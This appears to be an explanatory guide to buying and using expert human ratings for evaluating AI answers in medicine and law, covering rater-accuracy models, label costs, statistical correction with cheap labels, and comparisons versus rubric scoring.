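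The literature calls this the one-coin model, as if each rater tossed a single weighted coin for every item. In the version in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014), each rater has their own probability p of being right, and three raters are enough to estimate all three probabilities. A rater's margin over guessing is 2p − 1, and twice the agreement rate between two raters, minus one, equals the product of their margins. If X and Y agree on 74% of items, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. X's margin squared is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the margin is 0.8 and X is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 70% for Z. A planner can use this method to spot a weak rater without knowing any right answers, though it takes a few hundred shared items for the agreement rates to be steady enough.

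### Where the model fails

The model assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of the comparisons are obvious and experts can only guess on the other 54%. Two experts would still agree on 73% of items (46% plus half of 54%), but each would be right on only 73%, not the 84% the model implies. A majority vote would be no more accurate than a single expert, because adding more experts doesn't help when all of them are guessing.

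| Experts voting on each item | Majority is right if all items are equally hard | Majority is right if 46% are obvious and 54% are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% |

Real items lie between these two extremes. More elaborate models, such as the GLAD model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), give each item its own difficulty but need more ratings per item.

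The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model, a widely used relative of the one-coin model, and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. Professionals share textbooks and teachers. If most of them learned the same outdated advice, they will agree on wrong answers, and the formula will give a high accuracy estimate.

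The model fails most seriously when experts hold different norms, because then there is no single right answer for p to refer to. Suppose that 84% of psychiatrists think a reply needn't announce that it comes from an AI, that 16% think it must, and that everyone applies their own norm correctly. On replies where the norms conflict, two psychiatrists chosen at random agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Experts who share one norm and make mistakes 16% of the time would agree just as often. Under the model, the minority would count as raters who are nearly always wrong.

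A planner can tell carelessness from differing norms by checking who disagrees with whom, as well as how often. Careless experts disagree with everyone at similar rates, while experts with different norms form blocs. She can also ask each expert to rate some items again a few weeks later. An expert who slipped will often change her verdict, but one who follows a different norm will repeat it. Software that estimates the "true" label won't help. As *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out, the Dawid-Skene model assumes one true class for each item, so it discards the spread of opinion.

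### Choosing the experts

Matching the expert's specialty to the question is sensible, although the evidence for it is thin. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed no less when judging questions in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions the physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect. Specialists are the better choice for questions that need specialist knowledge, such as whether a lupus patient can stop a drug in pregnancy. For questions about a feverish child, family doctors are a better choice because they see such children every week.

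The evidence that jurisdiction matters is stronger. Hisada and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers twice, once against HealthBench criteria that had only been translated and once against criteria that physicians had adapted to Japan. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with new wording, compared with 7.3% of those with identical wording, where the changes were grading noise. In a chest pain case, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. When the Japanese number was used instead, 48 did. A physician who rates answers for patients in another country can also apply the wrong country's standards without noticing. The risk is greater in law, because a tenant's right to withhold rent can depend on which American state they live in. Raters should therefore be licensed where the user lives.

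A buyer should also verify the licence instead of relying on a job title in a sign-up form. Many regulators publish searchable public registers. The buyer should record each rater's specialty, country and years in practice, and ask for the same details about any "expert" labels that someone else collected. The first group of ClinConsensus physicians all held licences, but eight in nine were residents, which would matter to a buyer who expected senior clinicians. A licence also doesn't show that someone rates carefully. A trial batch of about 20 answers, a few of them with a planted omission, will show whether a new rater notices what is missing.

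### How many raters, and what to do with a split

Measuring agreement takes at least two experts per item, but two can't settle a disagreement. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. The planner can send only the ties to a third expert. If the model holds and p is 0.84, this gives the same 93% accuracy as having three experts rate every item, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. It takes an average of 2.27 ratings per item instead of three.

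A panel of three experts can miss that a question divides the profession. If professionals split 60 to 40 on it, three chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, while five will all agree only 9% of the time. The planner should therefore give a small sample of items to five or more experts, drawn from different schools of thought where she knows of them.

Each rater should write a one-line reason before seeing anyone else's verdict, so that the third expert can see why the first two disagreed. The reasons usually show which remedy fits the disagreement.

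| Why the experts split | What to do |
|---|---|
| One of them missed a fact or misread the answer | Adjudicate and correct the label |
| The question lacks a fact that the verdict depends on | Add the fact, or write a rule for answers that must do without it, and rate again |
| The criterion has two readings | Rewrite it and rate again |
| They hold different norms | Keep both labels and refer the question to whoever sets the policy |

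Hisada and colleagues' procedure suits the first three rows. Two physicians graded each answer separately, and a group centred on physician co-authors then settled their disagreements. The review also caught faults that the team had inherited from HealthBench. One rubric awarded seven points for advising a patient to stop a medicine and deducted ten for the same advice, a contradiction that more raters wouldn't have fixed.

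Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve disagreements like those among their psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion may only produce conformity and that a verdict would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position. Their argument holds for the last row of the table but not for a missed drug interaction. It also doesn't mean that every expert who invokes a philosophy deserves a separate label. The adjudicator should ask whom the norm an expert invokes protects, and from what, and set aside any norm that protects only the profession.

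Where experts still disagree, averaging their scores is the worst option. If Expert A scores a reply 4 and Expert C scores it 2, the average of 3 is a score that neither psychiatrist would give. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they rate, so that it can be recorded with each label. Lin and colleagues' result with stated criteria is a reason not to rely on the declaration alone, so the planner should also record who gave each label and check whether raters who declare the same approach rate alike.

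When experts apply different norms, a developer training a system has to choose one and can then train on the labels that apply it. A crisis line might choose a different norm than the developer of a general chatbot. For a test, the planner should report results separately for items on which the experts agreed and items on which they split, because a failure on the first group is a mistake, while on the second the system may only have agreed with the other psychiatrist.

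## What expert labels cost and how to divide a budget

The price of a label depends mainly on the rater's hourly pay and on how long one judgment takes. Anyone planning a panel needs to know this price, because five psychiatrists cost five times as much as one.

### Hourly rates

AI developers find many of their expert raters through intermediaries such as Mercor, which supplies professionals as contractors. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists pay of $130 to $180 an hour for work in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. Its *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* lists $100 to $150 an hour for work on transactions, compliance or patents, and $55 to $135 for general legal work.

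The average hourly rate that Mercor claims to pay seems to have risen during 2026. It was $86 in January, according to Angelo's (2026) *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* Later, Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic summary of American press reports, gave $105, and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, gave $111. Mercor has a reason to quote high averages because it is recruiting. AITraining.jobs' *Professional Designers*, a job board listing, gives a median of $80 for the board's open roles in law, medicine and finance.

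Scarce experts cost much more. Al Bayan reports a psychiatry role at up to $350 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites a Bloomberg report of $400 for civil rights attorneys. The nearest figure for lay raters is $12 to $25 an hour, which Dagens PS gives for simple tasks. The calculations below use $12, which may make lay raters look slightly cheaper than they are.

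### From an hour to a label

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, timed practising lawyers as they judged AI-written legal work. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. At $125 an hour, the value that the researchers put on the time of most of these lawyers, a comparison costs

1.92 / 60 × $125 = $4.00

A lay rater who works at the same speed for $12 an hour produces one for $0.38.

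Other tasks take longer. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to mark one legal answer against a full rubric. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025; also known as LongQAEval), a study of medical answers, found that physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate six of its sentences one by one. The study paid its physicians $25 an hour, far below Mercor's rates, so the table includes that rate too.

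| Task | At $25 an hour | At $125 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two legal answers | $0.80 | $4.00 | $12.80 |
| Mark a legal answer against a rubric | $1.97 | $9.85 | $31.53 |
| Rate a whole medical answer | $1.66 | $8.31 | $26.59 |
| Rate six sentences of a medical answer | $3.19 | $15.97 | $51.09 |

The prices for legal work are probably underestimates, because they are based on median times and a few slow judgments raise the mean above the median. Yang and colleagues recorded 242 hours over about 3,000 timed judgments, half of them comparisons and half rubric scores. The mean was 4.8 minutes, while the two medians averaged 3.3 minutes. If the mean for comparisons exceeded their median by the same proportion, each comparison would cost about $5.80. The lawyers also compared three answers to each task in all three possible pairs, so they read an average of only one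 new answer per comparison. Raters who get a new pair each time would have twice as much to read.

### Costs that the hourly rate leaves out

Sacra, a research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay the intermediary Mercor, so a customer pays between 1.4 and 1.7 times the contractor's hourly rate. Recruitment and training cost extra. An hour of paid training for one lawyer costs as much as 31 comparisons, so it is cheaper to hire a few experts and give each of them a lot of work, but then each person's habits have more influence on the result.

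Checking the labels raises the cost further. If two experts rate every item and a third breaks ties, each item needs an average of 2.27 ratings when experts agree 73% of the time. Together with the intermediary's share, this raises the price of a settled comparison from $4.00 to between $13 and $15, so a budget of $4,000 buys about 260 to 310 comparisons instead of 1,000. A planner who wants only a system's average win rate does better to spread single ratings over more questions, because the experts' mistakes partly cancel out. The extra ratings are worth paying for when each label matters by itself, such as when it becomes a fixed item in a test.

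Reading long documents can cost more than all of this. Some of the legal tasks came with contracts, briefs or deposition transcripts, and checking an answer against a transcript takes more than two minutes. Yang and colleagues suggested a limit of 20 minutes per judgment, and a judgment that long would cost $42. They acknowledge that raters' short times may partly reflect shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer.

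Delivery also takes longer than the total hours of work, because each expert may work only briefly each day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at its average rate. A thousand comparisons take 32 hours, so ten experts who each work an hour a day would need more than three days.

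### Fewer expert labels or more lay ones

Suppose that a planner has $4,000 to find out how often a new system's answers beat the old system's by professional standards. The money buys 1,000 expert comparisons or about 10,400 lay ones. Her estimate can be wrong because of chance, which matters less as she adds labels, or because of bias, a consistent lean towards one kind of answer. Adding labels doesn't reduce bias. The two combine as

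error = bias² + variance / n

Here the error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and n is the number of labels. A label that records a win or a loss has a variance of at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the experts have no bias, their error is 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00025, and its square root gives a typical miss of 1.6 percentage points. Chance alone gives the lay raters an error of 0.25 / 10,400 = 0.000024, a typical miss of only 0.5 points. The two purchases are equally good when the lay bias is

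√(0.00025 − 0.000024) = 0.015

so the expert labels are the better purchase if lay raters lean by more than about 1.5 percentage points. A larger budget leaves less room for bias, because it shrinks only the part of the error that comes from chance.

| Budget | Expert comparisons | Lay comparisons | Lay bias above which expert labels are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100 | 1,040 | 4.8 points |
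| $4,000 | 1,000 | 10,400 | 1.5 points |
| $40,000 | 10,000 | 104,000 | 0.5 points |

Even if experts charge $400 an hour, the threshold for a $4,000 budget is only 2.8 points. The gaps in the medical studies were larger. In Ye and colleagues' study, patients chose the AI answer 30 points more often than rheumatologists did. In Kremer and colleagues' study, the two groups seemed to agree, but they still differed by four points on how often Gemini's answer came first. A gap of that size could be chance in so small a study.

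Proving that her own lay raters lean by less than 1.5 points would cost a planner more than using experts. If lay and expert verdicts differ on 27% of items, both groups would need to rate about 4,800 items to measure the lean to within 1.5 points either way, which would cost about $21,000. Without strong evidence from elsewhere, she should assume the lean is large enough to matter.

All of this applies to qualities that need professional judgment. On clarity or fit with the user's aims, professionals may be the biased group. Lay labels are cheap enough that the planner can buy both kinds. A $4,000 budget covers 912 comparisons by clinicians on accuracy and omitted risks and 912 by parents on clarity and respect. Including the parents' comparisons raises the typical error in the clinicians' results only from 1.6 points to 1.7.

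### Why a larger lay panel repeats the mistake

Eleven lay votes cost $4.22, about the same as one expert vote, but taking the majority of those votes works only if most of the raters tend to be right. If each rater independently picks the professionally better answer 40% of the time, the majority will pick it only 25% of the time.

| Lay raters voting | Majority is right if each is right 40% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 65% of the time |
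|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 35% | 72% |
| 11 | 25% | 85% |
| 51 | 7% | 99% |

Voting cancels the errors that differ from person to person but reinforces the ones raters share. In the second column, eleven lay raters match a single dietitian or psychologist who is right 84% of the time under the simple model of hidden right answers. The lay raters may match the expert when judging whether a weekly meal plan has enough vegetables, but do far worse when judging whether it is safe for someone who takes insulin. A lay panel's average accuracy over a whole test hides this difference, so the planner should check accuracy separately for each quality being judged.

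### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

If cheap labels already exist for every item, a planner can use them to make a small number of expert labels go further. Statisticians call the cheap labels a control variate, meaning a second measurement that is easier to get and moves together with the one that matters. The method has three steps:

1. Collect a cheap label for every item.
2. Pick some of the items at random and have experts label those too.
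3. Start with the experts' average on the sample, and adjust it for how unusual the sample looks to the cheap raters.

As a formula,

estimate = expert average on the sample + w × (cheap average on all items − cheap average on the sample)

Suppose lay raters compare two systems on 10,000 questions and prefer the new one on 70%. Experts rate a random 500 of these questions and prefer the new system on 59%, while the lay raters preferred it on 71% of the same 500. The new system did slightly better with lay raters on the sample than on the full set. With a weight w of 0.5, the estimate is 59 + 0.5 × (70 − 71) = 58.5%. The lay raters' preference for the new system doesn't distort this estimate, because it raises both lay averages and cancels out in the subtraction.

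The best weight depends on how well a cheap label predicts the expert's, which the planner can estimate from the items that both groups rated. Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction with a model's predictions as the cheap labels. Its simplest form sets the weight to 1, which can make the estimate noisier than the expert labels alone, and does so slightly at 73% agreement.

When cheap labels cover a very large set of items and get the best weight, the share of expert labels saved is the square of the correlation between expert and cheap labels. If both verdicts are equally common and the cheap raters err equally often in each direction, that correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 73% therefore gives a correlation of 0.46 and saves 21% of the expert labels, while agreement of 90% gives a correlation of 0.8 and saves 64%.

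These savings are calculated as if the cheap labels were free. A planner who pays $0.38 for each lay label would use fewer of them and save less.

| Agreement with experts | Expert labels saved if cheap labels are free | Money saved if lay labels cost $0.38 and expert labels $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 8% | None |
| 73% | 21% | None |
| 80% | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 64% | 28% |

At these prices, lay labels are worth buying for this purpose only if they agree with the experts on at least about 78% of items. Below that, the planner should spend the whole budget on experts. The method suits cheap labels, such as user ratings she already has or labels from an LLM judge, though an LLM judge has its own biases.

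Disagreement among professionals also limits the saving. Where two dietitians agree on 73% of items, even a cheap rater who was always right would agree with one dietitian on about 84%, and the saving would be 46%. Lay labels save nothing on faults that lay raters never notice. If no lay rater ever marks a missing clot warning, their labels on that quality are all the same and can't predict the physicians' labels. The correction also fixes only the average, so a reward model trained on the 10,000 lay labels will still learn the lay raters' preferences.

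### Rating an answer sentence by sentence

Expert raters can also be biased, and changing the rating task may reduce that bias more than adding raters would. Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, a medical app. Each question had a physician's answer and new answers from two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Two groups of three physicians each took half the questions and rated every answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences, chosen at random and highlighted one at a time.

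The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of possible verdicts and ignores how often raters use each one. It tends to be higher than Cohen's kappa when nearly all answers get the same verdict, so the values here aren't comparable with the HealthBench physicians' 0.37. The ranges cover two ways of scoring the sentences.

| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
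|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Physicians can check one claim at a time for correctness, but they need the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. Neither rating single claims nor rating whole answers produced good agreement about risks. Bologna and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of spotting omissions and suggest testing checklists of risks.

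Judging single sentences also seems to have reduced a bias towards long answers. The physicians' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. GPT-4's scores were 0.92 and 0.98. A planner who collected only ratings of whole answers would have concluded that the models were more accurate than the physicians.

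Rating an answer sentence by sentence takes nearly twice as long as rating it whole, but rating only three sentences per answer keeps most of the benefit. Those ratings correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six sentences and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Three sentences are enough to compare systems, because the effects of missed sentences average out across answers. Clearing a particular answer for use requires more, since if one of its eight sentences is dangerous, a random three will miss it five times in eight.

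### Spending expert time where faults are likely

Serious faults in current systems are rare, so random sampling spends most of the budget on good answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians tested 6,924 conversations before the product launched and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, leaving about 28 that were not. If each review took as long as rating a whole answer did in Bologna and colleagues' study, and the physicians earned $155 an hour, the reviews cost about $71,000, or roughly $2,500 for each faulty response.

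OpenAI concentrated on difficult cases in HealthBench Professional, its test of clinical work. Physicians tried to provoke failures in about a third of the examples, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. If one conversation in ten is hard, and a system fails on 10% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 11 failures. A sample of the same size with 3.5 times as many hard conversations would contain about 36. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the planner then has to give each hard conversation less weight.

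HealthBench Professional also used several levels of physician scoring. Separately, three doctors each specified the correct sources for a subset of 355 examples that OpenAI used to check the sources cited by ChatGPT for Clinicians. Spending this much on each item makes sense for a benchmark because developers will reuse the item to test many systems. The same expense is harder to justify for a label that trains only one version of one system, because the label is useful for less time.

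Sending experts only the items on which lay raters disagree would miss the omissions that no lay rater notices, since lay raters agree on those items. A planner can send experts topics where mistakes are dangerous, such as drugs in pregnancy, but should keep part of the expert budget for a random sample.

### Limits that more money does not remove

The planner may not be able to find enough experts at any rate the budget allows. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as it can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in saying so, but rates of $350 for psychiatrists and $400 for civil rights attorneys also suggest a shortage. A higher rate can draw a rheumatologist away from other work, but it won't help if no rheumatologist who treats a particular rare disease is available that month. The planner should book scarce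 specialists first and fit the test around them.

Language narrows the pool further. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World into Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for physicians in the United States, up to $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines. The platform is probably hiring people for the language work on their language skills alone, so a Swahili-speaking cardiologist may charge much more. A planner who gets a very low quote for medical ratings in such a language should ask about the raters' training.

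Paying for expert raters doesn't guarantee that their credentials are valid. Bologna and colleagues checked their physicians' documents as well as they could, but warned that some might still be outdated, exaggerated or false.

Tired raters make worse judgments, and paying for longer sessions won't help. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians found rating sentences more mentally demanding than rating whole answers (4.5 against 4.0 out of 7) but less frustrating. The researchers shuffled the questions so that fatigue wouldn't always affect the same ones. The planner can do the same, keep sessions short, and repeat a few early items at the end to check whether verdicts have changed.

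Deadlines add to the strain. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is one worker's account, but an expert who loses pay for running over has little reason to keep looking for problems such as a missing warning. A buyer should ask a supplier how long raters get for each item and what happens when they need more.

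An expert rater also has a reason to ask a chatbot for her labels. This may be the most damaging problem, because it is hard to detect. The buyer pays an expert's rate for a language model's opinion. If the buyer is also using a sample of expert labels to correct an LLM judge, the judge's labels and the experts' will agree for the wrong reason, and the judge will appear to have no bias. Two experts who consult the same model will also agree with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they judged the answers themselves.

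Some projects forbid experts from using language models. ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that Chen and colleagues describe, imposed this ban on its 38 experts. A ban is hard to enforce on people who work from home, so the planner needs a way to check. She can include items on which she knows the leading models make a particular mistake, and look for experts who repeatedly make the same one. She can also have each expert rate a small batch on a supervised video call, then compare those verdicts and the time they took with the expert's unsupervised work.

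## Asking experts for comparisons or for rubric scores

Lawyers can compare two answers in less than half the time they need to mark one against a rubric, so a fixed budget covers more comparisons than rubric scores. However, the two tasks produce different information, and comparisons may not answer the planner's question.

### What the expert does

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent because her heating has been broken for a month. A lawyer comparing two replies can weigh anything that stands out, including qualities that are hard to write down in advance, such as how persuasive an argument is. If the lawyer instead scores one reply against a rubric, the rubric's author has already decided how much each point matters.

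A preference label is only relative, so one reply still wins even if both would get a tenant evicted. A system's win rate also depends on its opponents, so it can rise because the system was tested against weaker ones. With rubric marks, a developer can see which criteria a reply failed, outsiders can dispute the marks, and later systems can be scored on the same criteria. However, the rubric's author has to foresee what a good reply contains, and raters may let their overall impression of a reply influence their marks on single criteria (the halo effect).

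### Scoring two replies to the tenant

Benchmarks with weighted criteria commonly use this formula, which *Beyond Fluency* (2026) sets out in full:

score = (weights of positive criteria met − penalties for faults present) / total weight of positive criteria

The experts who wrote the legal and financial rubrics for *PRBench* (2025) gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. The score's denominator leaves out the negative weights because a perfect answer incurs no penalties.

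Imagine that the tenant's state lets her withhold rent only if she first gives the landlord written notice and then pays the rent to the court. She gets one of these replies:

- **Reply A:** "Yes, you can. Your state protects tenants whose landlords won't make essential repairs. Write to your landlord, keep a copy and photograph the broken boiler. If it still isn't fixed in a month, stop paying until it is."
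- **Reply B:** "Don't just stop paying, because your landlord could evict you. Your state lets you pay the rent to the court instead until the heating works."

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that she has to pay the rent to the court | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Tells her to give the landlord written notice first | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Warns that she could face eviction | +4 | Not met | Met |
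| Suggests keeping evidence | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Tells her she can simply stop paying | −6 | Present | Absent |
| **Score** | | (6 + 2 − 6) / 20 = 10% | (8 + 4) / 20 = 60% |

A lawyer comparing the replies would pick B too, but her label wouldn't record that B leaves out the written notice. The tenant could follow B and find that the court won't accept her money. If a third reply suggested asking the city's housing inspector to visit, which could get the heating fixed without any risk to the tenancy, the lawyer might well prefer it, but the rubric has no criterion for that suggestion.

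Totals can also mislead. A reply that met every positive criterion except the one on paying the court would score 60%, the same as B, although it leaves out the step that protects the tenant. Planners should read the marks on each criterion as well as the total.

Published scoring methods also differ in how they treat scores below zero. Without the letter and the photographs, reply A would score −30%. *Beyond Fluency* keeps negative scores, on the grounds that a misleading answer is worse than an unhelpful one. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) sets the minimum score at zero. A system that scores 100% on one question and −30% on another averages 35% under the first rule and 50% under the second, so the zero minimum makes systems that are occasionally dangerous look better.

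### Testing both tasks on the same legal work

Yang and colleagues built JudgmentBench to find out whether comparisons or rubric scores work better. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen tasks concerned transactions and 14 concerned litigation. Examples include rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour and charting the harms that a witness described in a deposition. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

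The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality, and judged that these differences realistically reflected what a senior lawyer might see in junior lawyers' work. The differences were subtle, and GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The researchers rejected methods that produced clearer differences because they didn't want the comparisons to be trivially easy.

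Fifty-one lawyers rated the answers. Eleven volunteered through two large American firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was ten years. Each lawyer worked through the tasks in random order, alternating between scoring three answers (one from each level) with the rubric and comparing the three possible pairs. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

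| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, ranked the three levels, and calculated Spearman's correlation with the intended order. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places. They then averaged the 30 results. Random orders would average 0, so the rubric scores did only a little better than chance.

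The win rate is the share of individual judgments in which a lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it more points, with a tied rubric score counting as half. Lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, and the near-perfect correlation comes from pooling them. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently picks the higher level at that rate, the majority will do so about 93% of the time. A single lawyer's comparison is therefore weak evidence about a particular answer, but many comparisons together can rank systems well.

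Pooling lawyers' ratings doesn't fix rubric scores in the same way. If a rubric awards points for things on which the levels don't differ, adding lawyers only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong ranking.

The lawyers agreed with the majority of the others who judged the same task and the same two levels in 66.2% of comparisons, but any two of them agreed only 55.3% of the time. These figures measure agreement about which level was better, because the lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers. The 55.3% is almost exactly the rate expected if each lawyer independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time (55.7%). Several lawyers gave rubric scores to the same answer on 206 occasions, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.442. Several lawyers compared the same pair of answers only three times, so the study can't show whether comparisons or rubric scores produce better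 agreement about the same answer.

### Language models on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues also gave both tasks to eight LLM judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's win rate for the higher level was 59.9% with comparisons and 42.7% with rubrics. Its orderings also matched the lawyers' more closely when both used comparisons (a correlation of 0.375) than when both used rubrics (0.200).

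The 42.7% rate is worse than guessing, and penalties explain much of the shortfall. From the intermediate to the excellent level, GPT-5.4 awarded slightly more positive points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), which cancelled out the gain. Without its deductions, it scored the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions changed little. It is worth checking whether a rubric with penalties deducts more from fuller answers simply because they contain more statements to fault.

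Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This doesn't make it a better judge of legal work, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have picked the higher level more often than either the model or the lawyers did.

### How much of the result is length

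To test the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the other answer to be longer than it by roughly the original difference. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. In 300 comparisons, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

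Yang and colleagues then split the lawyers' original preference into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q), assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers' preference exceeded chance. Without the effect of length, the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. That comparison is only suggestive, because nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics.

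The 66% is uncertain. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% confidence interval for the part of the preference not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%. Some of the length effect may also reflect quality, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers at greater length may have improved them. But the lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was large than when it was small, and a larger gap should probably have mattered more if they were rewarding extra analysis.

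### Doubts about the intended order

JudgmentBench has no independent measure of which answer was better. Its intended ranking is based on the quality the model was instructed to produce, and an instruction to be "excellent" doesn't guarantee a better legal answer. The instruction may also have changed the style in ways that a reader can spot without checking the substance.

The lawyers' marks add to this doubt. When they scored answers from different levels on the same criterion, they gave both the same points about three-quarters of the time. The excellent answer scored higher than the good one on 13.3% of criteria and lower on 11.1%. Either the rubrics were too coarse to register the differences, or the answers barely differed in the things the rubrics covered. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a survey of legal grading,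 favours the second explanation. He argues that the prompts changed all the qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they deal with, and rubrics are good at recording that. He also points out that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

The results by experience show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among lawyers with four to seven years in practice, the win rate was 18.7 percentage points higher with comparisons than with rubrics. Among the seven lawyers with at least 20 years, the advantage was only five points, because they picked the higher level in just 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less impressed by length, or disagreed with the intended order on the merits. The pattern holds only for the win rate. By rank correlation, the advantage was smallest among the least experienced lawyers, who completed just 33 tasks.

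Rubrics do better in other settings. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, graders' marks differed by 2.94 points with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one. A list of issues can separate students' exam answers because, like the tenant's replies, they differ in which issues they cover. JudgmentBench is good evidence that comparisons are fast and that pooled comparisons detect consistent differences between systems, but much weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better than a well-matched rubric would.

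### When clinicians preferred an answer they hadn't rated safer

Medical professionals have given both kinds of rating in larger numbers. The first version of *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, covered 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians, who didn't know which of 13 systems had written the answers. They also scored each answer from −2 to +2, where −1 means that the answer could mislead or omits something important and −2 means that it is dangerous.

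Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety. The detailed results in the later, larger version are less stark than that claim suggests. They come from 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians had scored both answers, and are shown below, slightly reworked.

| How the clinician had scored the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected one | 54.0% | 61.0% |
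| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Clinicians preferred the answer they scored as safer 93% of the time, and the one they scored as more accurate 97% of the time. Some of this consistency may be a halo effect, with clinicians giving higher marks to the answer they liked. The bigger problem is the middle row, about two comparisons out of five, because a developer who has only the label can't tell those comparisons from the rest.

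A preference label also doesn't show whether the winning answer was safe enough. Of 1,226 answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, 89.9% had a serious fault in accuracy or harmlessness, so many winners must have been faulty too.

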